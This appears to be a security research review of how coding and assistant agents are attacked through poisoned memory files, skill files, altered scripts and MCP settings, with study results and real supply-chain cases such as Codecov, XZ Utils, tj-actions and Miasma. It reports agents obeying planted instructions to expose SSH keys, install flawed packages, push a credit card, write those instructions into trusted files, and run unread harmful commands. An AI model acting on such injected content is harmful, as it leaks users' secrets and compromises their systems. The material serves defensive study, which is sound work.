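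The effect of provenance may be small. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of design with open-weight models, keeping a statement the same and changing only whether a label called its source trusted or untrusted. The label changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases where the statement pointed to an incorrect action, and in 1.7% where it supported the correct one. A file's name and history might have a much stronger effect than these written labels.

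## Tests with memory files and skill files already in the workspace

Many agents keep memory files, which carry a user's preferences, project rules and past decisions from one session to the next. Agents normally follow these files without checking who last edited them. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested how Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex responded to harmful instructions planted in such files.

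### Harmful instructions in memory files

The researchers built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with a small code project and notes on personal finance. The agent's software loads some memory files automatically at the start of a session. Others reach the model only if the agent opens them, and the automatically loaded files contain instructions to do so. In each trial the user made an ordinary request that did not mention the planted instruction.

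Each of the three harmful goals had its own file. An instruction in the project's automatically loaded file had the agent add code that would print the user's private SSH key, a secret that can give access to other computers. Another, in the notes on preferred software, had it install an outdated package with known security flaws. The third, in a file of general rules, had it recommend a particular credit card in answer to any question about money.

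The table gives the percentage of ten single-session trials in which the agent carried out the instruction. The "still there" columns give the percentage of separate three-session trials in which the instruction was still in the memory files at the end.

| Model | Key exposed | Still there | Package installed | Still there | Card recommended | Still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 60 |
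| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With ten trials, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%. In four batches of ten trials each, GPT-5.5's first session with the package instruction had success rates of 80%, 80%, 50% and 40%.

Gadgil and colleagues point out that the goals can't be compared with each other because each one used a different file. Opus may have refused to expose the key because the harm was obvious or because of the file used. For the same reason, the study can't show whether agents trust an automatically loaded file more than one they have to open. It also didn't test the same instruction in a new file, so it shows that established files can carry harmful instructions but not that agents were more likely to follow them because the files were established.

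GPT-5.2's 0% for the package is misleading because the model accepted the instruction as legitimate, even though it did not run the installation. In one example, it copied the instruction into the automatically loaded file and left the installation to the user. That file's history would then show that the agent had added the line, with no sign of an attacker.

Opus did question an established file when its contents clashed with the rest of the workspace. It objected that the credit card rule was about finance but sat in a general file, that it contradicted a rule on brand neutrality elsewhere, and that its insistent wording was typical of an injected instruction. These objections all concern content. The published explanation doesn't mention when the rule appeared or who added it, though a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its behaviour. The package instruction fitted its surroundings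 much better, and Opus refused it in only one of the ten trials, after recognising that the version had known flaws.

### What was left for later sessions

In the three-session trials, the user made a request that could trigger the instruction, then an unrelated one, then another that could trigger it. "Still there" means the instruction survived three sessions. The researchers did not test whether it would survive weeks of use.

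Models that refused an instruction did not always remove it. Opus never exposed the key, but it left the instruction in place in all ten trials. It typically ignored the credit card rule, recommended deleting it and asked the user for permission. Asking is cautious, but under the workspace's rules the agent was supposed to update its files without asking. Asking also leaves the instruction there for the next session, when the user may have switched to a cheaper and less resistant model. GPT-5.2 removed the key instruction every time, and GPT-5.5 removed it in eight trials out of ten. In the published examples, both models replaced it with a security rule.

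The paper's text says that instructions persisted more often with the Codex models in these trials, but its figures show the reverse, with averages of 87% and 97% for the two Claude models and 50% and 73% for the two GPT models.

Haiku exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of third sessions. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that it became less wary because the first session had already put the key-reading code into a project file. If so, the agent's own earlier output made the harmful code look normal, which would be the closest the study comes to showing an effect of familiarity. But this can't fully explain the rise, because in four of the ten trials the first session had not added the code, and Haiku still added it in the third. The rise from six trials to ten could also be partly chance, especially since Haiku's rate in the single-session trials was 80%.

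Haiku and GPT-5.5 installed the package in 80% of first sessions but only 10% of third sessions, a drop that is also easy to misread. The researchers attribute Haiku's drop to its finding the package already installed, and they report that GPT-5.5 behaved similarly.

A hostile instruction in one file may also affect how an agent treats another. Opus installed the package in 70 to 90% of first sessions, but in none of the ten trials where it had already seen the key instruction. The key instruction was still in the automatically loaded file, so Opus probably saw both in the same session and became suspicious. Opus also rejected the credit card rule, but still installed the package 70% of the time afterward.

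### How outside content gets into memory

Gadgil and colleagues started their tests with the harmful text already in the workspace. They had first tried to get agents to overwrite their own memory files by showing them untrusted outside content, and found this difficult. The paper doesn't report how many attempts they made or how often they succeeded, so the finding that outside content rarely changes memory is based on informal exploration.

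In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with personal agents. Their benchmark, WhisperBench, has 108 cases in which one hostile email among ordinary ones is meant to plant a false fact or preference. An attack fully succeeds only if the agent stores the false memory, doesn't reveal it in its reply to the user, and behaves differently in a later session because of it.

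Optimised emails were tested on 56 cases held out from the optimisation. When OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 checked the mail in the background, it stored the false memory in 54 cases, and the attack fully succeeded in 49. For an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 41 and 40. The attack fully succeeded less often when a user had just asked for the mail to be checked, in 42 cases for GPT-5.4 and 27 for Sonnet.

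The researchers began with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which a false memory, inserted directly, had changed GPT-5.4's behaviour on OpenClaw. This selection may make stored memories seem more likely to change behaviour than they are in general. It doesn't explain how the emails got into memory.

The quality of the emails probably explains much of the contrast with *Bad Memory*. Zhang and colleagues also tried five kinds of simple, hand-written attack, and none planted a false memory in GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. If the early attempts by Gadgil's group were of similar quality, these results would predict their failure. The choice of product is a weaker explanation, because the Sonnet agent was built with Claude Code's own development kit. The model also matters, because one of the simple attacks planted false memories in 96.4% of cases with Grok 4.1 Fast.

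The two groups also asked agents to do different things. Gadgil and colleagues wanted the agent to overwrite trusted files, which they suspect agents treat as privileged. A false fact or preference can be added as a new note, and an assistant that reads someone's mail is supposed to remember things from it. A lack of permission probably doesn't explain the reluctance in *Bad Memory*, because the workspace, at least in the published version, told the agent to save anything useful without asking.

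The user's request can make an even bigger difference. In *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the user asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and an outside document supplied a harmful one. If the agent didn't save it, the test allowed one follow-up request. OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, saved the harmful convention in 432 to 528 of 576 attempts (75 to 92%). The saved conventions then steered 59 to 76% of later decisions, or roughly 50 to 63% of all attempts.

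These agents were doing more or less what the user had asked, so the rates are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it merely came across a hostile document. The counts also warrant some caution, because for each combination of agent and model, the number of saved rules was exactly the same in all three repetitions of the test. That would be surprising if the repetitions were independent.

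Wang and colleagues tracked some rules for longer than the three sessions in *Bad Memory*. In a separate test on Claude Code with no follow-up request, GPT-5 saved the rule in 60 of 120 cases, and the rule was still there in 52 of them after four unrelated sessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash saved it in 48 cases, and it remained in 40. Most saved rules therefore lasted all four sessions, although that is a short time for an assistant that someone uses every day.

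The important step for file provenance is when the agent writes the memory, because this puts the claim from a stranger's email into the user's own file. Unless the system records the original source, a later session can't easily distinguish the claim from something the user said. A version history would correctly list the agent as the writer but wouldn't show where the claim came from.

One test by Wang and colleagues suggests that agents do respond to some labels. They kept a harmful rule the same and changed only a field stating which record it applied to. GPT-5 saved the rule in 72 of 120 cases when the field matched the record in the task, and in 48 when it did not. That label was about relevance, however, and the researchers did not run an equivalent test with a label for the rule's origin.

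### Obeying text and executing a script

A harmful instruction in a memory file works only if the model reads it and acts on it. The model has a chance to object, and each action it takes is a separate tool call. A harmful script can run in a single call without the model reading its code. To resist such a script, the model has to open the file before running it and then recognize that the code is harmful.

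The memory tests therefore can't show why an agent ran one of ClawSafety's paired scripts without reading it. When Opus ignored the credit card rule, the rule was already in its context. A model could reliably reject such text and still run a familiar script without reading it first.

The two routes often overlap. In the package trials, the agent read and obeyed an instruction, but the danger was in software whose code it had probably not read. In the key trials, Haiku turned text into code in a new project file, which would print the key for anyone who later ran it, including another agent that had never seen the memory file. By then, the harmful code would be part of the project, and Haiku would be its author.

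*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) directly compared two ways of adding harmful content to skills. Some versions stated the harmful action in the skill file's text, and others put it in a script that the text referred to. The benchmark pairs these attacks with ordinary user tasks across 23 skills.

For actions that are harmful only in some circumstances, the script versions succeeded 71.8% of the time and the text versions 53.8%. For openly harmful actions, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. The researchers report that the model often ran the script without checking it first. They also describe the average increase as over 30 percentage points, but their own figures show increases of only 18 and about 9 points.

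Hiding the harm in a script therefore helped the attacker, but the text versions still succeeded more than half the time. Agents often obeyed harmful instructions that they had read. This is hard to prevent with skill files because they consist entirely of instructions. Telling the model to ignore instructions in outside material would also stop the skill from working.

Copying a document to an outside server may be a routine backup or a theft, depending on whether the organisation has approved the server. Schmotz and colleagues tested how approval or prohibition affects agents by adding a policy to their standing instructions. Averaged over three models, agents carried out the planted action 46.8% of the time with no policy, 26.1% when the policy forbade it and 43.1% when the policy approved it. They did it less often when it was forbidden but no more often when it was approved, so they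 weren't simply following the policy.

### New skill files that agents acted on

The agents in this comparison often ran scripts inside skills that were new to them, as most models did in *Your Agent, Their Asset*. Agents therefore do not always scrutinize new files.

A larger test suggests the same conclusion, though with weaker evidence that anything harmful ran. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) started from 471 commands used in security testing. They are a different group from the one that made APEX-Harm. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, producing 2,826 skill files. The researchers put each file in a fresh project and asked Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code to build a simple web app. The skill file presented the harmful command as a required first step, and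 the scaffold approved every action automatically.

Over 5,629 completed runs, the reported exploitation rates were 95.5 to 96.1% for Gemini CLI and 71.6 to 74.0% for Qwen Code. The lower figure in each range comes from a majority vote by three language models that judged the transcripts. The higher figure adds runs the vote missed, in which the agent had clearly stated that it would run the command. The agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 112 runs, or 1.99%.

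Gemini's rate is a fairly reliable measure of what the agent said. Qwen's transcripts were much harder to judge, and the three judges individually put its rate at 22%, 72% and 95%. One of the researchers then labelled a sample of the disputed runs by hand, which led to an estimate of 70.9%, close to the majority-vote rate.

The researchers counted a run as exploitation if the agent said it intended to run the command. They confirmed that a command had run in only one case. They attribute this to their restrictive test environment and a 120-second limit per run, which they say cut agents off before the command finished. But they chose that limit because, in early trials, it gave both agents enough time to run the command or decline it. The time limit may well be the reason, but stating an intention does no harm by itself, so the exploitation rates don't measure the share of runs in which damage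 would have occurred.

The paper also leaves unclear how often the agents had read the harmful command before agreeing to run it. It describes the command as being in the skill file itself, so an agent that read the file would have read the command. However, some of its example transcripts refer to a separate setup script. In one of these, Qwen opened the script, saw that it would expose a system file and declined to run it. The published rates don't distinguish agents that didn't read the command from agents that read it and saw no problem.

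The study by Yang and colleagues does not compare new files with established ones, because every file in the project was new to the agent. The user had also told the agent to review the files for available skills and carry out the necessary steps, which gave the skill file a clear role even though it was new.

Neither skill study included Sonnet 4.6, the model that refused the new script in ClawSafety. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, carried out 46.3% of the openly harmful actions that Schmotz and colleagues planted in new skills.

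## Codecov, XZ Utils and tj-actions: supply-chain attacks through trusted names

Wei and colleagues compare the altered script in ClawSafety to a software supply-chain attack, in which they say the weakness is "the trust placed in a familiar name". In real attacks of this kind, users of Codecov trusted a web address, users of XZ Utils trusted a maintainer, and users of tj-actions/changed-files trusted a version label.

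### Codecov: a script altered at its address

Codecov sells a service that measures how much of a program's code its tests run. In 2021, many customers uploaded their results with a script called the Bash Uploader. Their continuous integration systems, which automatically build and test a project when someone changes it, typically downloaded the script from Codecov's website and ran it immediately.

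An attacker found a storage key that Codecov had accidentally left in software it published for customers to run on their own servers, and could use it to change the script that the website served. According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the only change was one added line, which sent the project's address and the system's environment variables to an outside server. Environment variables are settings that a computer passes to the programs it runs, and in these systems they often include passwords and access keys.

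The harmful version was available intermittently between 31 January and 1 April. Codecov counted 108 separate windows, or nearly two a day. A customer could have read a clean copy of the script in full and received the harmful version from the same address an hour later. This is a check-to-use gap in which the user's own files never change.

A customer discovered the attack on 1 April by comparing the hash of the downloaded script with the one Codecov published on GitHub. The two didn't match because the attacker had changed the script in storage but not the hash on GitHub. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) acknowledges that customers could always have made this check but that the company had not properly documented it. The attack lasted two months, so probably few customers were checking regularly. On 29 April, two weeks after Codecov publicly disclosed the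 attack, Stinner (2021) pointed out in *Code coverage on the CI* that the Python language's own automated tests still ran the script without checking it.

The total damage is uncertain. Cybersecurity Help's *HashiCorp discloses security incident following Codecov supply-chain attack* cites an earlier report that the attackers had used the script to get into hundreds of customers' networks.

### XZ Utils: a backdoor from a maintainer

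XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. The project's maintainer gave the attacker control, so the attacker did not have to steal a key.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack to 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch. Useful patches followed. In 2022, other correspondents pressed Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ as an unpaid hobby, to accept changes faster and share control. These correspondents were probably invented, since most of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

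The first harmful release, version 5.6.0, came out on 24 February 2024, nearly 28 months after that first patch. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March. Both contained a backdoor that affected SSH, the program administrators use to log in to computers remotely. On a vulnerable machine, the attacker could have run any command without logging in.

Linux distributions, the groups that assemble Linux systems for users, often build XZ from a release file that the maintainer prepares. In the two harmful releases, this file contained trigger code that was not in the public repository. The rest of the backdoor was in the repository, but it did nothing without the trigger code. Collin, who posts as Larhzu, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both release files.

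Comparing the release with the repository would therefore have revealed the trigger code, but releases normally include some generated files that the repository lacks, which makes the comparison harder. A reviewer would have needed to regenerate those files and look for differences, or avoid using the release file. Arch Linux switched to building XZ from the repository on 28 March. That removes this trigger, but a maintainer who can change the repository could put harmful code there too, although someone would be more likely to notice it.

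Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor without such a comparison. Freund noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using a lot of processing power, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) reports that a failed login took about 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it. Freund first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to XZ itself and published a warning on 29 March.

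By then the harmful versions had reached mostly pre-release systems, including Debian's testing version and the Fedora Linux 40 beta. Far fewer machines were affected than would have received the backdoor if those systems had gone into general use.

### tj-actions: version labels moved to harmful code

GitHub also lets projects automate their work with ready-made components called actions. One of these, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a proposed change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it in March 2025. A project usually refers to an action by a version label, such as "v45". Anyone with write access to the action's repository can make that label point to different code, even though it looks permanent.

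An attacker put the same harmful commit, or saved set of changes, into all 361 labelled versions of the action, according to *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025). A cautious team that had stayed on an old, well-tested version was as exposed as one that used the latest, even though nothing in the team's own files had changed.

The harmful code printed passwords and keys into the logs of automated runs, which anyone could read if the project was public. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) found no evidence that the code also sent the secrets to an outside server. The security firm Endor Labs, whose analysis SecurityWeek reported, found that only 218 of the 23,000 repositories, about 1%, had leaked secrets. Most of the leaked secrets were access tokens that expired at the end of the run.

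StepSecurity, where Sharma works, discovered the attack when its monitoring software flagged a connection to an unexpected network address. It had confirmed the compromise by 17:00 UTC on 14 March. Sharma estimates that the attack began about an hour earlier, while Esler dates the harmful commit to 16:57, only minutes before StepSecurity confirmed the compromise. As a precaution, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations in *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) to audit their projects from 12 March onward. GitHub removed the action at about 14:00 on 15 March and restored a clean version eight hours later.

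The maintainers of changed-files were also victims of a moved label. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (Gil, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) traces the campaign to November 2024, when the attackers began with the SpotBugs project. From there they gained access to another group of actions, reviewdog, and on 11 March they pointed a reviewdog label at harmful code. The changed-files project ran an action that depended on that label, which exposed an access token with permission to change the project. The attackers first targeted Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, but could not use the secrets they obtained there.

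Pinning would have protected most users. A project that names an action by the full hash of an earlier commit keeps running that commit even if someone moves the label to another one. The pin covers only the code that the project names, so if a pinned action calls a second action by label, someone can still change the second one. A pin also works only if software enforces it, and pins on plugins for coding agents have not always been enforced.

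The available records would have been of limited use to an investigator. The harmful commit listed a legitimate update bot as its author. The attacker could do this without access to the bot's account because Git lets anyone creating a commit enter any author name. GitHub marked the commit as unverified, but that is a weak warning because many legitimate commits are unverified too. GitHub's audit log for free accounts also does not record changes to version labels.

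### Why a valid signature or hash may not help

The value of a hash comparison depends on where the second hash came from. The table shows how different checks would have turned out.

| Comparison | Codecov | XZ Utils | tj-actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's current hash | Mismatch | Match | Match |
| Hash saved before the attack | Mismatch | Mismatch, as for any new version | Mismatch |
| Publisher's signature | Script had none | Valid | Commit unverified |
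| Public source code | Mismatch | Extra code among legitimate extra files | Match |

A customer was able to expose the Codecov attack by comparing hashes because the attacker controlled the script but not the published hash. In the tj-actions attack, a user who looked up the version tag's current hash would have received the hash of the harmful commit. Only a hash recorded before the attack would have revealed the change.

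Even an older hash would not have helped with XZ, because everyone expected version 5.6.0 to differ from the previous version. Someone still had to decide whether the new version was safe, and most users left that to the maintainer.

Checking the signature would not have helped either, because hashes and signatures don't protect users from a publisher who signs harmful code. On a Fedora mailing list, Persson noted that Fedora's XZ package had included Jia Tan's public key since May 2023, and that the later release files had apparently been signed with the matching secret key. The check would have correctly passed, because Jia Tan was an authorised publisher and had made the release.

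An honest publisher can also lose control of a key. The software company HashiCorp used the Codecov script in some of its automated systems. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) reports that the attack exposed the secret key the company used to sign the lists of hashes for its downloads. A thief with that key could have signed a list containing the hash of a harmful program, and the program would have passed both checks, but the thief would still have needed a way to get it to users. HashiCorp found no evidence that anyone had misused the key. The company replaced it on 22 April, up to 81 days after the exposure began.

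These checks stop an attacker who can change a file but cannot issue a release in its publisher's name. Many attackers are in this position, including the one who altered the Codecov script. Catching a harmful release that was authorised requires judging the code or its effects. With XZ and tj-actions, people noticed the effects first.

### Miasma: from packages into the workspace

In June 2026, a worm (a harmful program that spreads by itself) called Miasma extended this kind of attack to the settings of coding agents. The security company Tenable counted at least 89 compromised packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, in three waves between 1 and 5 June. Tenable traced the campaign to a developer's stolen credential, which had been in criminals' logs for seven weeks before anyone used it.

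The worm's packages had valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of how and where a package was built. The attestations met the highest build level of SLSA, a standard for such records. As with the XZ signatures, such a record can be accurate even when the code that went into the build is harmful.

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) examines how the worm altered one JavaScript project. A single commit, presented as a routine dependency update, added six files. Five were settings files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and npm, meant to start the sixth, a script that stole credentials for cloud services and code repositories. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories across the campaign.

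Tenable independently reports the attack on coding assistants, dates it to the third wave, on 5 June, and names the same three agents and editor. *The Miasma Worm Targets Codex CLI* (2026), a post on a personal blog, also lists OpenAI's Codex as a target and says that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories that day. Tenable includes Microsoft's Azure repositories among those affected but does not give that number.

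Some of these settings files can contain a hook, a command that an agent's software runs at a set moment, such as the start of a session. The user usually has to accept a trust prompt once, but SafeDep says developers tend to click through it without reading. After that, the software starts the script without a call from the model, and the script may never appear in the model's context.

Miasma is therefore a poor test of the explanation that Wei and colleagues offer for Sonnet's behaviour. The files in SafeDep's example were new, and they ran because the software looks for settings in fixed places. Even a model that always read a script before running it could not have stopped them. Only the project was familiar, and a developer who had used it for years had little reason to expect that opening it would run something new.

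Dataminr, a company that tracks security threats, reports that the Miasma worm encrypts its harmful code differently for each infection, so a list of hashes from known infections will miss new ones. A baseline of the project's own files flags any change, but it has to cover added files as well as altered ones. Dataminr also warns that the settings may remain after a victim replaces the stolen credentials, in which case the next session could expose the new credentials.

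### How well the comparison with ClawSafety holds

The tj-actions attack is the closest match to the altered script. Thousands of projects referred to a version label, much as the notes and to-do list in ClawSafety referred to a script. The attacker changed what the label pointed to without changing the projects' references to it. Codecov is nearly as close a match, but with a web address instead of a label. In all these cases, the contents went unchecked because the name was familiar.

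XZ is a weaker match because its users knew they were getting a new version and relied on a maintainer's judgement about the changes. In the invented sales office, it would be as if Maria, who wrote the weekly report script, deliberately added harmful code and announced an improved version. A rule to inspect any file changed since its last review would flag her new version, but only a good inspection would find the harmful code.

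Users of all three tools had also run clean versions without trouble, often for years. Sonnet had probably never seen the original script, so it had weaker grounds for trust than Codecov's customers.

Outsiders could alter the published tools only by obtaining a storage key or a bot's access token or, in the case of XZ, by winning a maintainer's trust over more than two years. In a workspace, a colleague, another program or the agent itself may be able to overwrite a script without any special key, and there may be no log of the change. However, anyone who can edit files there already has some access to the victim's system, whereas a supply-chain attacker alters the file to gain access.

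The number of recipients affects the chance of discovery as well as the damage. Suppose that each user independently has a probability q of checking a file in a way that would expose the attack, and of reporting it. With N users, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If one user in 1,000 is that careful, the chance of having at least one such user is 63% among 1,000 users, almost 100% among 23,000, and 0.1% in a workspace with one user. The customer who checked Codecov's hash protected everyone else, but a private script doesn't have many users who might do the same. It usually has no publicly listed hash either, so the owner needs to have saved a baseline in advance. Having more users doesn't help if the usual check can't detect the attack. Even a million users verifying XZ's signature would have found nothing wrong, because the signature was valid.

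The biggest difference is that an agent can read code before running it. An automated build system follows a decision someone made when setting it up, perhaps years earlier, and has no step for inspecting a script. Sonnet could have opened the altered script, as it did the new one. The supply-chain cases show that changing the contents behind a trusted name works against systems that never inspect them. They don't explain why an agent that sometimes inspects scripts didn't inspect this one, and they lend no particular support to the idea that the name was the reason.

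Reading the files would have helped more in some of the real incidents than in others. The trigger code for XZ was in a kind of file that reviewers expect to find in a release, and most of the backdoor was not in readable code. The Codecov script was ordinary text, but the harmful instruction was a single line, at line 525 according to Codecov's notes. Sonnet caught a script that openly wrote out access tokens, which doesn't show that it would notice one bad line among more than 500. Comparing the Codecov script with an earlier clean copy would have left a reader only the harmful line to examine.

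## Approvals that survive file changes in Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI

Many coding tools prompt the user for approval before running anything that a project's settings specify. This protects the user only if what runs later is what they approved. In 2025, the security company Check Point found that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, did not ensure this. Check Point named the flaw MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136).

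### Cursor: an approval attached to a name

The flaw concerned MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A project's settings can list the name of each server it uses and the command that starts it. Teams often keep these settings in the project's shared repository to give everyone the same tools, so anyone with write access to it can change them.

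Cursor asked the user to approve each server the first time it appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) report in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the server's name alone. An attacker could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace its command. Cursor ran the new command without a prompt, and did so again each time the colleague reopened the project.

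Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), says an attacker could make the change through a shared repository or by editing the file on the victim's machine. An attacker who can already edit files on the machine gains less from the flaw. But someone with permission to edit the repository could run commands on the computer of every colleague who had approved the entry.

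Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. MITRE's official record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), followed on 1 August with a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. Check Point published its findings on 5 August.

The release notes for version 1.3 did not mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the fix themselves. Any change to the MCP settings, even an added space, now triggered a prompt, and the change took effect only after the user approved it.

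The approval therefore depends on the exact text of the settings. Reformatting a line triggers a new prompt even though the command does the same thing. The check may also miss real changes, because if the approved command runs a script stored elsewhere in the project, someone can alter that script without changing the settings. Check Point's published test covers only the settings, so it doesn't show whether Cursor would detect a change to the script.

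### Trust in a whole folder

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the command-line agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, request broader approval, covering the whole folder, when a user first opens a project. If the user trusts the folder, the tool loads the project's settings, which can start MCP servers, run hooks, approve some tools in advance or add to the model's instructions.

In February 2026 the security company Mindgard reported to all three companies that this trust also covered later changes to the settings. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes the same sequence in each product. Suppose Maria, from the invented sales office, opens the reporting project in March, when its settings are harmless, and trusts the folder. In June an intruder takes over Tom's account and changes the command for one of the project's servers. Maria downloads the latest version as usual.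 When she opens the agent to ask for a small repair, its software runs the changed command without asking her again.

This is a check-to-use gap. Maria made her check in March, and every later session relies on it.

In Claude Code, Mindgard changed the command of an already approved server and found nine other routes, some of which leaked data or injected instructions instead of running code. Codex's project settings could also affect its rules on when to ask for approval and its sandbox, which limits what commands can reach. Gemini CLI warned users by listing the project's servers in its first trust dialog, but it didn't warn them when the servers later changed.

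An independent researcher, felixbillieres, also reported that Claude Code stored an approved server's name and never compared the command with the one the user had seen. Cursor had fixed essentially the same flaw the year before.

Trusting a folder doesn't approve every command the model may later request, because those requests still go through the tool's permission check. Mindgard's summary, that approving a folder approves every future change to every file in it, is therefore too broad. Programs named in settings are more exposed because the agent's software starts them itself. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) demonstrated one way to exploit this in Codex and another in Claude Code, neither of which needed a response from the model or approval of a shell command.

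Check Point and Mindgard both describe demonstrations, not attacks on real users. Datadog mentions a real case close to Mindgard's sequence. Three malicious npm packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever a developer reopened a compromised project. The Miasma worm planted similar settings.

### What the user agreed to

All three companies closed Mindgard's reports without treating the behaviour as a flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI classed theirs as informational, and Google marked its report as intended behaviour that it would not fix. Nobody seems to dispute how the software behaves. The companies' reasons come mostly from Mindgard, which is not a neutral source, though felixbillieres gives a similar description of Anthropic's position.

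Anthropic held that trusting a workspace means trusting what its repository contains from then on. It said users should rely on normal development practice to catch bad changes, including code review, in which colleagues examine a change before accepting it. OpenAI also pointed out that the user had already trusted the repository, and it warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them.

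A good argument for this position is that anyone who can change a project's settings can usually change its ordinary code too, and the developer will eventually run that code. Asking for approval again when the settings change would leave the rest of the project as exposed as before, so it wouldn't solve the problem for users who can't trust their colleagues' changes.

Mindgard's first reply was that users see only what the folder contains when they approve it. The dialog doesn't tell them that they are also agreeing to every later change, including changes by people who have not yet joined the project. An approval given in January also covers changes made by a thief who steals a colleague's access token in March or a contractor who arrives in July.

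The trust dialogs differ in how much they tell users. Gemini CLI displays the servers and hooks it has found. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that Claude Code's dialog had become more generic by May 2026 and no longer mentioned MCP servers. Adversa AI also found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the command-line versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot all preselected the answer that trusts the folder, so users could accept by pressing Enter once. Pressing Enter is therefore weak evidence that a user considered whether to trust future contributors.

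Mindgard argued that a code reviewer could easily miss a one-word change to a settings file among forty changed files, particularly if the reviewer didn't know that the word would start a program. Review can also come too late. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes a maintainer who trusts their own project and, months later, uses Claude Code while reviewing a stranger's proposed change. Any hostile settings in the proposal can run on the maintainer's computer during the review.

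This also weakens the comparison with ordinary code. A developer who downloads an update can read it before running the program or its tests. But changed settings can take effect as soon as the developer opens the agent, which they may be doing to read the update.

### Approval fatigue

Mindgard responded to the concern about prompt fatigue by arguing that these settings rarely change once a project is set up. It expected most users to see no prompts in an ordinary week. That is plausible, but Mindgard gives no measurements, either of its own or in its account of OpenAI's reply.

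Suppose a developer works on ten projects, each of which changes its agent settings four times a year. A tool that asked about every change would produce 40 prompts a year. If one change in 200 is hostile, the developer will see one hostile change every five years on average, among 199 harmless ones. By then the developer may be reading only one prompt in four, so the prompts would stop only a quarter of hostile changes even if the developer recognised every one they read about.

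A quarter is still better than none. Fatigue makes a prompt less useful, but it would make users less safe overall only if they also started clicking through more important prompts. That could happen, given the unread trust prompts that SafeDep described. But clicking through without reading also weakens the companies' position, because an approval that nobody read is a poor basis for trusting several years of later changes.

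OpenAI also pointed out that several tools might each ask about the same change. With two tools, the developer in the example could face 80 prompts a year. Mindgard accepted that this needs coordination but did not think it justified leaving out the check.

The number of prompts also depends on how the check is designed. Cursor's check prompts the user even when the only change is an added space. A check that ignored formatting changes, or changes the user had made, would interrupt people less often, but it would need a reliable way to tell which changes were harmless.

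Mindgard proposed that when a user approves a folder, the tool should hash the settings and any files they refer to. At the start of each session, the tool would compare the hashes and, if anything differed, show the old and new versions and ask for approval again. Showing the change should help, because a user can judge one altered line much faster than a whole file.

Mindgard would also display who committed the change, which would not have helped against the false author name in the tj-actions attack.

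### Changes since the reports

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, already asked users to confirm their trust when a server's configuration changed, according to documentation that Mindgard quotes. This and Cursor's fix show that asking again is practical, but they don't settle how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should treat the many other settings that can run code.

The table gives the most recent public evidence on what happens when a project's MCP settings change after approval.

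| Tool | What the approval attaches to | New prompt after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor before 1.3 | The server's name | No |
| Cursor 1.3 | The text of the settings | Yes, for any change |
| VS Code | The server and its configuration | Yes |
| Claude Code | The folder and, separately, the server's name | None in the 2026 tests |
| Codex | The folder | None in Mindgard's test |
| Gemini CLI | The folder or its parent folder | None in Mindgard's test |

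OpenAI has made the most progress. Its *Advanced Configuration* lists settings that Codex now ignores when they come from a project, showing a warning at startup. The list includes three of the five settings Mindgard had named, which could redirect the agent's model traffic or run a notification command. It does not include the other two, which control the sandbox and approvals.

OpenAI has also made Codex skip a new or changed hook until the user reviews it, which seems to conflict with the argument that asking again would cause too much fatigue. But the review doesn't cover MCP servers. When Datadog Security Labs tested Codex in August 2026, a project's server started as soon as the user trusted the folder.

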